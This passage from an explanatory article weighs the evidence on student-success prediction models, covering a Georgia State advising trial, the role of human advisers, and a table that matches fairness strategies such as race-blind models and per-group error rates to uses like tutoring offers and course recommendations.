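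That is an impressive effect for an advising programme, but the trial compared a whole package with ordinary advising, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the alerts. It was one of eleven trials of the same package at different institutions, and the only one with significant benefits. If the package had no effect anywhere, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one of the eleven trials showing a significant benefit on a given measure. Georgia State's gains on several measures make luck a less likely explanation, but another university has little reason to expect the same gains.

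The advisers probably contributed a lot. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three of the advisers' actions may have drawn on information the software could not have, such as money troubles or family circumstances. They say "plausibly" because their statistical test can rule out this kind of expertise but cannot prove it. If they are right, a university that buys the alerts without hiring the advisers is leaving out much of what worked.

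*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses mathematical analysis to reach the related conclusion that expanding the capacity to screen people does more good than improving the predictions, unless the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. A university with 600 appointments and 1,000 struggling students might therefore gain more from hiring another adviser than from adversarial debiasing. The university can also test whether flagging students for help improves their grades. When more students qualify than it can serve, it can choose by lottery among those with similar scores, then compare the later grades of students who were and weren't chosen.

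### Matching the strategy to the use

The table gives a starting point for each common use. The race-blind model appears often because it carries the least legal risk in the United States and the other strategies improved on it only slightly at Berkeley. The adversary that receives the true grade is more speculative because the evidence for it comes from income data rather than course grades.

| Use of the prediction | What to put first | Strategy to try first | Main check |
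|---|---|---|---|
| Offering tutoring or advising | TNR in each group, at the number of places available | Race-blind model; race as an input only where the law allows it | Whether students who get the offer do better than similar students who don't |
| Opening advanced courses or honours | TPR in each group | Race-blind model with a low cut-off for everyone | Number of capable students turned away, by group |
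| Recommending courses | TPR and TNR together | Race-blind model, tested against an adversary that receives the true grade | Whether either rate falls for any group, over several training runs |
| Showing students their chance of a good grade | Calibration in each group | Race-blind model without weights | Predicted and actual shares of good grades, by group |
| Any of these, with a bought model | The measure for that use | One cut-off for everyone, chosen on the university's own students | How many predictions change, for whom and in which direction |
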